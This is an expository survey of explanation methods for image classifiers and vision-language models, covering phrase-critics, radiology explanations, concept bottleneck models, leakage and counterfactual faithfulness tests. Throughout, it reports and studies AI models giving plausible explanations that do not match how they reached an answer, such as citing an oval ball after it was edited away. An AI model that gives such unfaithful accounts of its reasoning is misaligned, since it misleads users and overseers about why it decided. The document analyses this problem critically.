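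### Checking the words against the picture

In *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), Hendricks, Hu and colleagues added a second model, the phrase-critic, to address these invented features. The 2016 system first writes 100 candidate sentences for a photograph. A program splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak". A localisation model, trained on everyday pictures, then draws a box around the part of the image that best matches each phrase, and the phrase-critic scores how well all the phrases and boxes fit together. After discarding candidates that are poor English, the system keeps the one with the highest score.

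To train the critic, the researchers altered true sentences slightly, for instance by changing "yellow belly" to "yellow beak", and required the true version to score at least one point higher. Randomly chosen false sentences had worked less well, because they were often obviously wrong or accidentally true.

In a test on 2,000 photographs, online workers judged every phrase correct in about 60% of the chosen sentences, compared with about 52% when the system picked the most fluent candidate. So about 40% of the explanations still mentioned a feature that the workers couldn't find. One explanation said a bird had a red beak, when the beak was black and was holding a red fruit.

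The critic makes the text more factually correct, but it has no connection to the bird classifier. A box around the eye shows where the localisation model found something matching "red eye", but the classifier may not have used that part of the image. The system's sentences about why a bird is *not* some other species have no connection to the classifier either. The system takes phrases typical of the other species, finds the one that fits the photograph worst, and negates it. For example, it says a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it "does not have a long flat bill". No one tested whether the classifier's answer would change for an auklet with a long flat bill.

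Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built a system that answers questions about pictures or names the activity in them, then explains its answer with a written reason and a heat map that marks the relevant parts of the picture. They also collected a new kind of training data. Annotators saw a picture with the correct activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because...", which yielded 54,090 reasons for 18,030 images. A second collection has 41,817 reasons for answers to questions. Judges rated 38.2% of the system's activity explanations as good as or better than a human's, compared with 22.9% for a version trained on plain descriptions instead of reasons.

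The explaining part of the system receives the image features, the question if there is one, and the answer. It uses these to compute an attention map, a 14-by-14 grid of weights that determines how much each region contributes to the text. The answering part has its own attention map. Park and colleagues compared both maps with regions that people had marked as evidence, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

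| Task | Answering part's map | Explaining part's map |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Naming activities | 0.01 | 0.39 |

They present this as better pointing, and it is if the aim is to point at evidence people would accept. It also means the two parts weighted the picture differently. For activities, the answering part's map was almost unrelated to the regions people marked. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what drove an answer, but a user who took the displayed map as the source of the answer would probably have been misled.

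### Learning from radiologists' reasons

Crowd workers can explain everyday photos, such as one of someone mowing a lawn, but explaining an X-ray takes a radiologist, whose time is expensive. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the reasons that radiologists already write in their reports. The researchers searched 227,827 reports for phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for", which usually link a finding to a diagnosis. A labelling program identified the conditions in each sentence, and twelve rules, based partly on a radiologist's advice, determined which condition was the evidence and which was the diagnosis. For example, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) counts as evidence for pneumonia.

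The resulting dataset, MIMIC-NLE, pairs X-rays with 38,003 explanations. One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and found 92 correct. The filters removed explanations that relied on the patient's history, but some of the remaining ones still referred to changes since an earlier scan, which a single image cannot show.

The accompanying system rates each of ten conditions as negative, uncertain or positive. For each condition rated uncertain or positive, a text generator receives the image features, all ten ratings and the condition's name, and writes a sentence. During training, errors in the text are also used to adjust the image network, so its features have to contain what a radiologist would mention. Kayser and colleagues call their models self-explaining for this reason, but the constraint is weaker than the name suggests, because the layer that makes the diagnosis can ignore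 any of those features. The effect on diagnosis was mixed: on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the image network scored 65.2 by itself and 66.4, 64.6 and 62.5 with three different text generators.

The generator receives the true label during training, so it learns only from correct diagnoses. Afterwards, it receives the predicted label. If the classifier wrongly predicts pneumonia, the generator produces the kind of sentence that radiologists write when pneumonia is present. Rio-Torto and colleagues point out that human-written data can't easily fix this. Developers would need reference explanations for every combination of right and wrong predictions, and each classifier makes different mistakes.

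A clinician rated the generated sentences and the radiologists' own sentences for 50 X-rays on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. The radiologists' sentences averaged 3.20, and those from the three generators averaged between 2.60 and 2.90. The radiologists' score was low mainly because the clinician disagreed with the report's author, sometimes because the clinician lacked information about the patient.

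Later systems add more outside knowledge. Rio-Torto and colleagues describe one by Hamza and colleagues that retrieves medical terms from a database built from other patients' reports. It then gives a vision-language model these terms, the image and the classifier's predictions. The system achieved the best results on MIMIC-NLE, but the retrieved terms don't show how the classifier reached its prediction.

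### Justifying another model's label

A general vision-language model can write explanations without the special training. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, the skin classifier gave GPT-4V only its label, and a choice between two labels carries at most one bit of information. Everything else in the explanation had to come from the photograph, the instructions and GPT-4V's own training. In a second experiment, for doctors, the classifier chose among 34 diseases, which raises the limit to about five bits.

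The instructions presented the classifier's label to GPT-4V as an established diagnosis and asked for the reason for it. GPT-4V was told to list only criteria it was certain of, as bullet points, and to add nothing else. This format left it no room to object that the mole looked harmless, even when the classifier was wrong. For doctors, the instructions dropped the ABCDE rule and asked for an explanation suited to someone with basic knowledge of dermatology.

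Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and for how much they could support a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues counted an explanation as high quality if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 on both. One example in their paper met this standard although the label it supported was wrong, so a high score for the text doesn't show that the label is correct. Agreement among the dermatologists was only fair to moderate, so the scores are rough.

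This design is popular because it works with any classifier, doesn't require a collection of explanations, and can be adapted to a different audience by changing the instructions.

### One model that answers and explains

If a single vision-language model produces both the answer and the explanation, no second model is needed to infer the reasons for the answer. *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025) distinguishes predict-then-explain systems from explain-then-predict systems, which people now usually call chain-of-thought reasoning. The two differ in whether the answer or the explanation is generated first, and only the part generated first can influence the other.

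When the answer comes first, the probability of the whole reply is

p(answer | image) × p(explanation | image, answer)

The model has already written "melanoma" when it begins the explanation, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. The explanation has to fit that label, much as GPT-4V's had to fit the classifier's. Unlike GPT-4V, the model still has access to the numbers from which the answer was computed. It could in principle report on them, but training on human explanations doesn't specifically reward it for doing so.

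When the explanation comes first, the order of the factors changes:

p(explanation | image) × p(answer | image, explanation)

If a model writes its explanation first and then predicts from both the image and the explanation, the text can affect the answer. However, the model can still predict from the image alone, without using the text. A concept bottleneck model prevents this by computing the prediction only from the scores of named features.

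Kayser reports that vision-language models trained on explanations from radiology reports diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately with larger scale and chain-of-thought prompting. This suggests that writing reasons first can improve an answer, though the larger scale also contributed. It doesn't show that the reasons given for any particular X-ray determined the diagnosis, and Kayser lists chain-of-thought among the kinds of explanation that researchers have sometimes found to be unfaithful. In the experiment that covered parts of X-rays, the models usually kept their answers when the region a radiologist had marked was hidden. Such a model could still name that region in its explanation, before or after the answer.

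### What similarity to a human reason measures

Developers trained most of these systems on sentences written by people and graded their output against such sentences. BLEU counts the runs of words that a generated sentence shares with a human reference, METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words.

These measures are crude even as tests of whether a sentence is good. If the correct explanation is "opacity at the right base suggests pneumonia", then "opacity at the left base suggests pneumonia" matches six of its seven words but puts the disease in the wrong lung. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark that used human judges to compare four explanation systems, reports that such scores correlate only weakly with human judgement. On chest X-rays, Kayser and colleagues found that the scores generally reflected the clinician's ratings poorly.

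They therefore designed another measure, which checks whether the generated sentence and the radiologist's cite the same clinical evidence. The generator that scored highest, at 78.0%, was the one the clinician had rated lowest. About 77% of the explanations in MIMIC-NLE cite a lung opacity (a patch that is whiter than it should be), so a generic sentence that mentions an opacity will usually match. Like the other text scores, the measure also left out wrong predictions, where a misleading explanation could do the most harm.

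A better measure of similarity would still not measure faithfulness. Suppose two classifiers both label the mole "melanoma", one because of its border and the other because of the ruler beside it. The dermatologist's reference explanation is "irregular border" in both cases. A generator attached to either classifier lowers its training loss by writing "irregular border", and later gets the highest score for it. If the second generator correctly wrote "there is a ruler beside the mole", it would score lower. Neither the loss nor the score depends on the classifier's actual reason, so training rewards plausible explanations, which are faithful only where the classifier happens to rely on the same features as the expert.

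Scoring explanations against human references penalizes explanations of wrong predictions. In the results of Park and colleagues, the generator's CIDEr score was 58.7 when it received the true activity and 22.0 when it received the activity that the model had predicted. Part of the drop came from explanations that justified the model's wrong prediction, as they should. If the model mistook an activity for vacuuming, the system pointed to something that resembled a vacuum cleaner, whereas the human reference gave reasons for the true activity.

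Rio-Torto and colleagues found the same problem in X-rays. In one of their examples, the radiologist's sentence mentions an opacity that the classifier hadn't detected, so a faithful explanation should leave it out. Such mismatches were the norm. A system trained on the radiologists' sentences produced 1,107 explanations, and only 128 of them were for predictions whose diagnosis and evidence both matched the reference. The classifier was weak, and a better one would agree with the reference more often.

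The argument about the ruler shows only that training on human explanations doesn't guarantee faithful text. They conclude that such training gives plausible but unfaithful text, which is too strong as a general claim and isn't supported by their own test. When they covered the regions the text referred to, the prediction changed for 97.6% of the explanations from the conventionally trained system and 91.5% to 95.7% of those from the two versions of their alternative.

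### The case for a good justification

Hendricks and colleagues, like most of their successors, aimed for justifications that readers could check against the picture. Kayser cites research in which clinicians said they wanted explanations to help them justify their own decisions in light of a prediction, which is a different need from understanding the network.

Park and colleagues found evidence that such justifications help. They showed people a picture, the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's answer, and asked whether the system had been right. The system had been right in half of the cases.

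| What people received | Questions about pictures | Naming activities |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text from a system without pointing | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and pointing | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The explanations gave useful information, but mostly about what the system had answered. If the correct activity is mowing a lawn and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, the reader can tell that the system was wrong but not how it went wrong. The participants could also see the correct answer, which a patient with a suspicious mole does not have.

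Without it, the value of a justification depends on whether the reader can judge the evidence and on which label the generator had to justify. All of the label-conditioned systems justify a single label. A list of reasons for "melanoma" would be more informative beside the best list that the same generator could write for "nevus". If the second list were just as convincing, the reader would know that the first was weak evidence. The bird experiment with swapped labels came close to this comparison, but readers could spot the false label because its explanation named colours that the bird didn't have. They would have no such clue with an ordinary mole that has a slightly uneven edge.

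## Systems that tie the words to the model's own computation

Concept bottleneck models first score a list of named features, called concepts, and then compute the label from those scores alone. An explanation can therefore list the scores that produced the label.

### Computing the label from named features

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as

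ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g is a neural network that turns the image into one score per concept, and f turns the scores into the prediction ŷ. The function f never receives the image and is usually simple, often a weighted sum. Suppose a model for moles has three concepts.

| Concept | Score from g | Weight in f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.80 |
| Several colours | 0.7 | 1.5 | +1.05 |
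| Symmetrical shape | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.30 |
| Constant | | | −0.65 |
| Total | | | 1.90 |

The total is melanoma's lead over nevus, the same 1.9 as in the earlier example, so the probability is again 0.87. A short program can insert the largest positive contributions into a template to produce "Melanoma, because of an irregular border and several colours." GPT-4V could have written the same sentence, but here it is derived from the model's own arithmetic.

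The user can also change the scores without retraining the model. If a dermatologist finds the border smooth, she can set its score to 0, which lowers the total to 0.10 and the probability to 0.52. If she also sets symmetry to 1, the total falls to −1.10, the probability falls to 0.25, and the label changes to "nevus".

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with a model that scores knee X-rays on ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and grades arthritis on a four-level scale. Replacing two of the ten concept scores with the true values cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, so corrections from a radiologist who sometimes misread the X-ray would reduce the error less.

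They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and teaches f to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches g first, and then teaches f using g's scores, mistakes included.
- Joint training teaches both at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error.

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to matching each score to its named concept. When λ is small, training can adjust the scores to predict the label best, even if they no longer match the concepts. In one joint model for knee images, with λ at 0.01, replacing the model's scores with the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse, so its score for "bone spurs" evidently no longer measured bone spurs.

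A bottleneck can also make a model rely less on some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The joint bottleneck got 52% of the test birds right, compared with 37% for the ordinary classifier. Several species share each concept, so the background predicted a concept such as "black wing" less reliably than a species such as "crow".

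### Concepts without concept labels

Someone has to label the concepts in the training images, and for X-rays that means a radiologist. In 2022, researchers began to replace the labellers with two models. A language model lists the features of each class, and CLIP scores how well each feature fits the image. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how closely they align.

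Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 for useful features for telling a hen, say, from other things in a photo. Their system scores a class c for an image x by averaging over the class's list of descriptors D(c):

s(c, x) = (1 / number of descriptors) × sum of φ(d, x) over all d in D(c)

The term φ(d, x) is CLIP's score for descriptor d. The system predicts the class with the highest average score and gives that class's best-matching descriptors as the explanation. This requires no training on the task, and users can edit the descriptors. For example, GPT-3's list for "wedding" had the groom in a tuxedo, and adding clothes such as a kimono or a dashiki made the system much better at recognising weddings from other cultures. GPT-3 also made mistakes, such as listing a taste and a smell for jackfruit and describing a Vespa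 scooter as a wasp, which is what "vespa" means in Italian.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) introduced LaBo, which adds trained weights. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second model cuts them into short phrases, and a program removes the class names. A selection step keeps about 50 phrases per class, favouring those that fit few classes and together cover varied appearances. CLIP scores each phrase against the image, and the classifier f learns a weight for each one.

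Both systems rely on CLIP to process the image. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) start from any trained network instead. They add a layer with one unit per phrase and train each unit to respond to the images that CLIP matches with its phrase. They then delete phrases too close to a class name and units that don't respond reliably to the images matched with their phrase. For ImageNet, this leaves 4,505 phrases, and each class uses only 25 to 35 of them.

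The early systems were usually a few points less accurate than ordinary classifiers. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found that the best combinations had nearly closed this gap. Training the bottleneck partly to imitate an ordinary classifier helped, but using a stronger image network helped more.

| System | Images | Bottleneck | Ordinary classifier |
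|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, 2020, joint training | 200 bird species | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | Average of 11 collections | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023 | ImageNet | 72.0% | 76.1% |
| Tapli and colleagues, 2026, best combination | 100 ImageNet classes | 96.1% | 96.6% |

With very little training data, a bottleneck can be more accurate than an ordinary classifier. Given one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% and the ordinary classifier 51.7%, because GPT-3's knowledge made up for the missing images. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a bottleneck that matched or beat the ordinary classifier on all six of its image collections. The bottleneck's concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active features out of a large set.

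### Hidden information in the scores

High accuracy would be good news if the concepts had earned it. In many bottleneck models they have not, because of leakage. A concept score leaks if it carries more information about the label than the true concept does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes this as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted concept, C the true one and Y the label. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose g gives irregular borders a score of 0.91 when there is a ruler in the picture and 0.84 when there isn't. The user reads "irregular border" both times, but f can learn to treat the small difference as evidence of melanoma.

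In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the models' accuracy the true concepts could explain, using the bird photographs that most of this research uses. They trained classifiers on people's annotations of each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The gap is large, although 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations are noisy (one online worker labelled each photograph) and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label misses.

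Part of the cause is the usual training labels. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy annotations by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings". A photograph can therefore be labelled with a leg colour even when the legs are not visible. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet bottleneck models predict them with about 95% accuracy. The easiest way to do that is to recognise the species first and then fill in its typical features. If a model does this, its explanation is backwards, because the model inferred the features from the species.

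Saralajew and colleagues traced where the extra information entered. They froze the concept scores and trained a simple classifier to name the species from them. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the scores came from a standard network, which can use the whole picture. Its accuracy fell to 43%, near what the annotations support, when each score had to come from a single patch 33 pixels wide. Joint training of the patch-based model raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The two networks differ in more than patch size, so these figures show only approximately how much of the extra information came from each source.

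Concept embedding models leak information in another way. They represent each concept with a list of numbers but show the user only a summary score. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on annotations of individual photographs, it named 67.5% of the species correctly. A classifier given only the summary scores named 52.2% correctly, so the rest of the evidence was in numbers the user doesn't see.

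Tapli and colleagues point out a more basic fault in many recent models, including the label-free kind. If the step from embedding to concepts and the step from concepts to label are both linear, they merge into one:

W₂(W₁h) = (W₂W₁)h = Wh

where h is the image embedding. Take an embedding with just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and two "concepts", A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ − h₂. The last layer can recover h₁ as (A + B) / 2 and h₂ as (A − B) / 2, so it can do everything an ordinary classifier could, whatever names A and B have. Tapli and colleagues tried this with names made of random letters and with vocabulary from Roman law. The models still got more than 85% of images right on 100 ImageNet classes.

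*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that random concepts very probably keep separable classes separable if there are enough of them, and that the number needed grows in proportion to the length of the embedding. In tests reported by *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), trained concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones. A bottleneck's accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that its concepts mean anything.

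### Scores that don't follow their names

Even without leakage, a score called "irregular border" may depend on something other than the border. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) raised this concern early, after saliency maps for individual concepts did not match anything meaningful in the image.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured, for six kinds of bottleneck, how much of each concept's Grad-CAM map fell on the body part that the concept names. The averages were 26% to 40% for birds and 6% to 7% for the small parts in another collection. Grad-CAM is coarse, so low figures for small parts are weak evidence against the models. A test with artificial pictures provides stronger evidence. Each picture showed a bird with one attribute swapped for another, and the models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is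 worse than guessing. They had apparently memorised which attributes go together in each species.

Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a reader could not have explained the change from the scores.

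The patch-based model did respond to the blurring, but often to the wrong part. It judged body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, because the head identifies the species best and the training labels were the same for every bird of a species. Only 18% of its body concepts peaked near the body, compared with 46% when the model was trained on labels for individual photographs.

A further risk with phrases written by a language model is that CLIP may not associate them with the same things a person would. Yang and colleagues took the ten images that CLIP matched most strongly with each LaBo phrase and asked people whether the phrase applied. On average, people said it applied to 14.1% of the images. Small, blurry images in some collections lowered the figure, but it is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the concepts are largely understandable and factual.

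A correct phrase may also convey little. In LaBo's skin model, "dark brown or black" is among the three most important phrases for melanoma, and nearly the same words are among the top three for ordinary moles. This wording doesn't separate the two diagnoses, though the weights and scores may still do so.

### The random-word result

Menon and Vondrick's system keeps the class name in every phrase, as in "hen, which has a beak". Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, kept the name and replaced the feature with random words ("foot loud") or random characters. Averaged over eight image collections, the results with a small version of CLIP were:

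| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34% |
| Class name and GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56% |
| Class name and random text | 58.57% |

With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions beat the random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points. The benefit seems to come mostly from averaging. Thirty variations on "a photo of a waffle" give a steadier estimate of what CLIP associates with waffles than one phrase, even if the variations are nonsense.

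The descriptions also had a smaller effect than it first seemed. Menon and Vondrick reported a gain of 4.5 points on ImageNet with the small version of CLIP, but they left out the opening "A photo of a", which CLIP's developers recommend. Roth and colleagues restored those words and measured a gain of 1.1 points.

CLIP does respond to the meaning of descriptions. When Roth and colleagues gave each class another class's complete list of descriptions, accuracy fell to 55.03%, below the result for names alone. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to random text and a broad category such as "food" raised accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%. Still, the experiment shows that a rise in accuracy after adding a description does not prove that CLIP used it.

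*PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used Menon and Vondrick's system on 200 bird species to separate the effect of the species' names from that of the descriptions.

| | Correct descriptions | Descriptions swapped between species |
|---|---|---|
| With species names | 53.78% | 52.88% |
| Without species names | 5.89% | 0.59% |

Guessing would give 0.5%, so the descriptions carry some information, but nearly all the accuracy comes from the names. An explanation that lists "a long tail" and "a red throat" leaves out the bird's name, which was the main thing CLIP compared with the image.

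### How far the remedies go

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to yes or no, so that f can't use the difference between 0.91 and 0.84. Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in such models. On birds, the models lost little or no accuracy. But on a collection with 158 classes and only 40 named parts, they got about 10% right. Models with graded scores got 71% to 75% on that collection, and an ordinary classifier got 77%. A classifier that received the true parts got about 12%, so most of the graded models' accuracy there must have come from information that the part names don't express.

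Rounding doesn't always help, either. In the concept embedding model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on majority-vote labels, it lowered the accuracy recoverable from the scores only from 69.7% to 69.5%. A pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can identify a species as well as its name can. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows the same effect in a system that searches for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it. After random text replaced every concept name, one or two concepts could still be enough for a correct prediction, because a label that appears only on pictures of hens, for example, identifies the class whatever the label says.

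Measures of leakage can also mislead, since a model may show little leakage only because it doesn't use its concept scores to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no measured leakage predicts the label from the image instead.

Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step into the concept layer to stop the two linear steps from merging. Irrelevant names then lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the 100 ImageNet classes, so the choice of concepts began to matter. But the models with meaningless concepts still did far better than guessing, and Tapli and colleagues say their final models need further checks for leakage.

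Pham and colleagues removed the class names. Their system, PEEB, finds twelve parts of a bird in the photograph, compares each with a written description of that part, and adds up the twelve scores. It identified 64.3% of the birds correctly, but only 0.9% after the researchers swapped the descriptions between species. The text clearly matters, although a system trained on these descriptions could have learned some of them as codes for species. Users can add a new species by describing its parts. For example, PEEB labelled an eastern bluebird "indigo bunting" because it had no entry for the bluebird. The researchers made one by copying the bunting's twelve descriptions and changing those for the throat and wings, and PEEB then labelled the bird correctly.

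*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck, and a text classifier chooses the label from that caption. On the classes the model most often got wrong, adding one typical feature of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points, which shows that the label depends on the caption. But the experimenters used the correct answer to choose the feature, so any hint about the answer may have produced part of the gain.

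There is also a case for accepting some leakage. If the concept list is incomplete, as with the 40-part collection, a model that uses only those concepts will miss information, and a doctor may prefer the more accurate model. Saralajew and colleagues accept leakage if developers find out where the extra information comes from before they credit the accuracy to the concepts. A text explanation from a model with leakage lists only some of the reasons for its prediction.

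### Putting internal features into words

A bottleneck has to be built into the model. Other methods describe what individual units in an already trained network respond to. They automate a step that Achtibat and colleagues did by hand, which was to look at example images and choose names such as "red spot".

MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, collects the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and generates a description of them. It favours descriptions that are much more probable for those regions than for images in general, such as "striped fur" rather than "animal". CLIP-Dissect, from the same year, chooses from a fixed list of phrases. It records how strongly the unit responds to each of many images, uses CLIP to score how well each phrase fits the same images, and picks the phrase whose scores across the images are most similar to the unit's responses.

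Suppose a unit in the mole classifier responds to one of four photographs.

| Photograph | Unit's response | CLIP score, "sticking plaster" | CLIP score, "ruler" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Oikarinen and colleagues use a version of the score in their label-free models that rescales each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry so that strong responses dominate, and takes the cosine between columns. A cosine of 1 means identical patterns. "Sticking plaster" gets 0.98 and "ruler" gets −0.03, so the unit's name becomes "sticking plaster". Oikarinen and colleagues discard any concept that scores below 0.45 on images held back from training.

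The name can be wrong because the right phrase is missing from the list, because CLIP misjudges the images, or because the unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. MILAN's developers scored its output by comparing it with descriptions written by online workers who had seen the images that activated the same unit most strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) objects that this assumes each unit has one correct description, which isn't true of a unit that is polysemantic or responds to a graphical pattern nobody has a word for. It recommends testing how well the description matches the unit's responses across images.

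Checking a unit's description beyond the images that activate it most takes many more judgements, including on images that activate it weakly. A unit whose strongest images all show plasters might also respond to any pale rectangle, and those images would not reveal this. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cuts the cost of rating about thirtyfold by choosing images with importance sampling, a statistical method that concentrates on the most informative cases.

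More recent systems often describe the features of a sparse autoencoder, because these should be less polysemantic than a network's original units. Whether they are depends on the measure. Alshami and colleagues tested the concepts of five recent systems, three of them built on sparse autoencoders, using the fifteen highest-scoring images for each concept. When a vision-language model described the highlighted regions of these images, the descriptions varied so much that every system appeared highly polysemantic. But most concepts appeared visually consistent when an image network compared the regions directly.

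Alshami and colleagues trust the visual measure because it agrees with user studies by the systems' own developers. They may be right about the features, but a text explanation also has to put those features into words. If a vision-language model describes similar-looking regions in many different ways, the name in the explanation may depend partly on which regions the model happened to be shown.

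A stricter test is to generate images from the description and measure the response to them. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) did this for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, using computer models of the neurons. In one of the two areas studied, images generated from the descriptions pushed 96% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, while random images did so for about 10%. The procedure could carry over to image classifiers, but the figures don't, because they are for biological neurons.

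An explanation needs to accurately name what a unit responds to and show whether the unit affected the diagnosis, and in which direction. In the melanoma classifier described earlier, plasters counted strongly against melanoma, so a sentence that only listed "sticking plaster" under the label "melanoma" would name a real feature but wrongly suggest that it supported the diagnosis.

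## Testing an explanation by changing the image

Without looking inside the model, a tester can change a feature of the image that the explanation cites and ask again. If the first answer depended on that feature, the new reply should change in a way that fits the edit.

Researchers first did this with text. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tested small language models that answer a question and give a reason. In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One pair described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, followed by "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither" and gave the reason that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit" in the second sentence, the model answered "contradiction"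 and gave the reason "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

The general test is to insert words that change the answer, and then check whether the new explanation mentions any of them. Atanasova and colleagues found insertions that exposed unfaithful explanations for 37%, 52% and 59% of the inputs, for the worst model on each of three datasets.

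They also built new inputs from the explanations. In another task, the model has to pick the sentence that defies common sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model correctly picked the second and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." The researchers then replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation. If the model had relied on the explanation, it should still have picked "Monkeys have long necks", but it picked "Monkeys have short necks." On this task, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed in this way, depending on the model.

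A failure in these tests is more informative than a pass, because a model could pass both and still give unfaithful explanations of other inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which applies the insertion test to newer systems, notes that an insertion that leaves the answer unchanged provides no evidence about faithfulness. Even when a model fails, its explanation may be faithful, because the inserted word may have shifted the model's attention to something else in the sentence, which the explanation then reports correctly. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not check. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises the more basic objection that tests of outputs measure only whether a model is consistent with itself.

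### Editing the features that a model cites

Editing an image is harder than editing text, since even smoothing a border means repainting part of a photograph. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) uses AI image editors to make the changes and automates the rest of the test. An enlarged version, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), adds a check on the edits.

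1. Show a vision-language model a picture and a question. After it answers, ask in the same conversation which visual features led to the answer.
2. Have a language model list the features that the explanation cites, and keep at most two, the most important ones.
3. Have the language model write an instruction for the image editor, covering what to keep, what to change, how to blend the change in and what to avoid. The editor applies the second edit on top of the first.
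4. Check that each edit is local. A detection program outlines the object in question, and the edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. An edit that fails gets one more try. If it fails again, it drops out of the test.
5. Show the model the edited picture and ask for an answer and an explanation again.
6. Have a language model judge the new reply. The answer score A is 1 if the new answer fits the edited picture, and 0 otherwise. The explanation score E is 1 if the new explanation relies only on features that the edited picture still has, and 0 otherwise.

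With k edits, the result is

consistency score = (1/k) × sum of Aᵢ × Eᵢ

An edit passes only if both scores are 1. Suppose a vision-language model labels a mole "melanoma" and cites its irregular border and several colours. The editor smooths the border, then makes the mole an even brown in the same picture.

| Picture | New reply | A | E | A × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth border, several colours | "Melanoma, because of the several colours" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
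| Smooth border, even brown | "Melanoma, because of the irregular border" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The smooth-bordered mole still has several colours, so the judge can accept "melanoma" if the explanation no longer mentions the border. The even brown mole has none of the features the model cited, yet the model repeats its answer and cites a border that isn't there.

One of the published examples shows a similar failure. A model identified a sport as rugby and gave the oval ball as the reason. When the editor replaced the ball with a round soccer ball, the model still answered "rugby" and wrote that the ball was oval. In a more successful case, a model dated a street scene to the 1950s by its cars. After the editor replaced them with cars from the 1990s, the model answered "1990s" and cited one of the new cars.

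### What the scores mean

The 2026 benchmark has 300 pairs of pictures and questions: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about how objects are placed in space.

| Model | All | Everyday scenes | Driving | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
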